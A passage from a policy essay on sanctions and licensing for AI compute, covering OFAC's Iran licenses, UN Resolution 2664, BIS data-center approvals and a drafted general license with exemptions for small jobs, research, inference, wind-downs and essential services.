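In May 2024 OFAC moved D-2's terms into its permanent regulations, with some additions, but access still seems to have been poor afterwards. Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) describes tests over home internet connections in Tehran in December 2025, which found Google Cloud, the coding platform GitLab and the software tool Docker blocked. The article blames suppliers for going further than sanctions require. That is plausible, because a general license permits companies to serve customers but doesn't require them to. But we can't tell from the tests how much of the blocking went beyond the sanctions, since the license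 might not have covered everything a scientist would do on Google Cloud.

General licenses are also easy to withdraw. On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended several others for Iran, including those for personal remittances and academic conferences (OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026)). It gave people about two weeks to wind down, and any payments for the wind-down had to go into blocked accounts in the United States, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*. A hospital couldn't plan a five-year research program around permission that could end on two weeks' notice. A compute statute should require longer notice unless officials find actual abuse.

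### Resolution 2664

UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted on December 9, 2022, exempts aid from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions programs. The exemption covers payments, goods and services "necessary to ensure the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance" or to support basic human needs. Unlike D-2, which lists permitted services, the resolution mostly lists permitted providers, including UN agencies, the Red Cross, charities taking part in UN relief plans, and their contractors. These providers must make reasonable efforts to keep benefits away from sanctioned people.

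In March 2010, before it adopted Resolution 2664, the UN Security Council exempted urgent aid in Somalia from its asset freeze there. But the US material-support law, section 2339B, remained in force, so American charities could still be prosecuted during the famine. Resolution 2664 has the same limitation. Within two weeks of its adoption, OFAC added matching general licenses to many of its sanctions programs, but neither the resolution nor the licenses amended section 2339B.

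The humanitarian exemption from the sanctions on ISIS and al-Qaeda was due to expire after two years, but in December 2024 the UN Security Council extended it with no end date in Resolution 2761. Aid groups had argued that banks and suppliers wouldn't change their procedures for a temporary rule. They generally reported that the exemption had helped, though some banks still delayed transfers. The exemption doesn't cover sanctions that a country imposes on its own, so the United States had to issue a separate 180-day license for relief payments after the February 2023 earthquake in Syria.

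A compute treaty could copy the list of exempt providers, because a cloud company can confirm that its customer is the World Health Organization much more easily than that a job is medical. But a barred laboratory could offer an exempt body free technical help and then run its own work through that body's account. The treaty should therefore exempt only work that the body itself controls. It should also require every member to amend its criminal law as well as its sanctions rules.

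### Asking for permission first

Large or unusual projects need individual approval, called a specific license, which lets officials examine the customer and set conditions but takes time. BIS's rules give the government up to 90 days to decide an export application or refer it to the president. That is as long as the hypothetical rental lasts, and too long for a start-up with three months of money left.

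The Secretary of State's approval power in section 2339B(j) would have helped little in Somalia, because it doesn't cover money or trucks. The subsection also forbids the Secretary to approve anything that "may be used to carry out terrorist activity". If Congress put similar words in a compute law, officials could approve almost nothing, since a chip that can model proteins can also help with a forbidden training run. A better test is whether the license's conditions make that misuse unlikely.

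BIS can also approve a data center instead of each shipment. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2024), suppliers can send advanced chips without individual licenses to approved foreign data centers, except in arms-embargoed countries. An applicant normally has to list its current and potential customers, explain how much compute their uses need, and describe its security. Its government must also give the United States assurances about safe use. Once approved, the data center must accept American inspectors and report twice a year on its customers and how they use the compute.

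This is probably the best model for large cloud companies, because the reports let officials check how customers use the chips long after delivery. It doesn't suit small companies. BIS expected only ten applications, and the AI Diffusion Rule then added conditions that a three-person reseller couldn't meet, such as windowless server areas and either round-the-clock guard patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response time (BIS).

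Approval can also become a political target. An older BIS program gave similar status to the Chinese factories of the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK hynix. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025) reported that in August 2025 BIS called the program a loophole and announced that it would remove the factories from it.

### A draft general license for compute

The list draft needs a general license most, because it forbids even harmless rentals to a listed laboratory. A license would also protect honest suppliers from civil penalties if a small customer later turned out to be a front. It could read:

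> A supplier may provide compute that this law would otherwise forbid if the compute is for (1) small jobs, up to 10,000 chip-hours per customer in any 90 days; (2) medical or safety research on a project that the institution has registered, up to 2 × 10^24 operations per institution per year; (3) running a finished model for outside users, without training it further; (4) winding down a contract, with 14 days to return ordinary data and move innocent users elsewhere; or (5) keeping a hospital, utility or emergency service running at its usual level. No supplier may use this license if it knows that the compute will go toward a forbidden training run.

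The chip-hours are for an H100, so a real license would need a conversion table for other chips. Suppliers would also have to keep records of which clause they relied on.

**Small jobs.** At the speeds assumed for the rental, 10,000 chip-hours come to about 1.4 × 10^22 operations and cost $20,000. The start-up with one chip would use 2,160 of those hours. A laboratory would need about 700 accounts of that size to reach 10^25 operations. If it opened them all at one cloud company, the company could see the constant exchange of data that the training would require, so the license should exclude accounts that work on the same job. If it spread them among many companies, slow connections would hamper the training.

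An exception for small amounts of compute could still allow a forbidden run if its limit is too high. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Running for a year, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the illustrative threshold for a forbidden run.

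The clause for medical and safety research is the easiest to abuse, since the shell company in the rental already claims to design proteins. But the limit can't be very low, because ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. Registration would let officials call the hospital or university and ask whether the project exists. A five-week-old company with only a mailbox shouldn't qualify as an institution.

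Safety research is harder to define because a barred laboratory may sincerely believe that its own project qualifies. Projects above the limit should need a specific license, and so should any project that deliberately trains a model to have dangerous abilities. Five cooperating institutions could still reach 10^25 operations together, so the registry should flag projects that share staff, funding or code.

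**Running a finished model.** BIS's 2025 conditions for trusted data centers expressly allowed customers to rent compute to run models. They also allowed further training of an advanced model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be 2.5 × 10^24, or about four-fifths of the compute in the invented rental. The draft omits the allowance for further training because a laboratory could use it repeatedly.

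Even without that allowance, running a model is hard to separate from training one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the best ones. A laboratory could generate the answers on licensed chips and do the learning on its own chips. Requiring that the model serve outside users would help, since the provider can check whether requests come from thousands of people or a single site. The clause should also exclude any model that officials have barred because running it is dangerous.

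**Winding down.** A wind-down clause that covered the laboratory would help it finish training. If the cloud company discovered the truth on day 40 and let the job run for another 14 days, the laboratory would complete 60% of the rental's training. The company should therefore still have to stop the laboratory's job and keep its files. The 14 days are for other customers, such as the 300 honest clients of a reseller that has also served a barred laboratory. Any money owed to the laboratory should go into a blocked account, as under OFAC's Iran license.

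**Essential services.** Suppose a listed conglomerate runs a hospital's records on rented servers. Cutting off the servers could endanger patients, but adding more could free the conglomerate's own chips for the forbidden run. The recommender exemption in the November 2026 rule might have a similar effect. Limiting supply to the hospital's average use over the previous six months removes most of that advantage. The hospital itself should confirm what it needs and, where possible, take over the contract and pay the cloud company directly.
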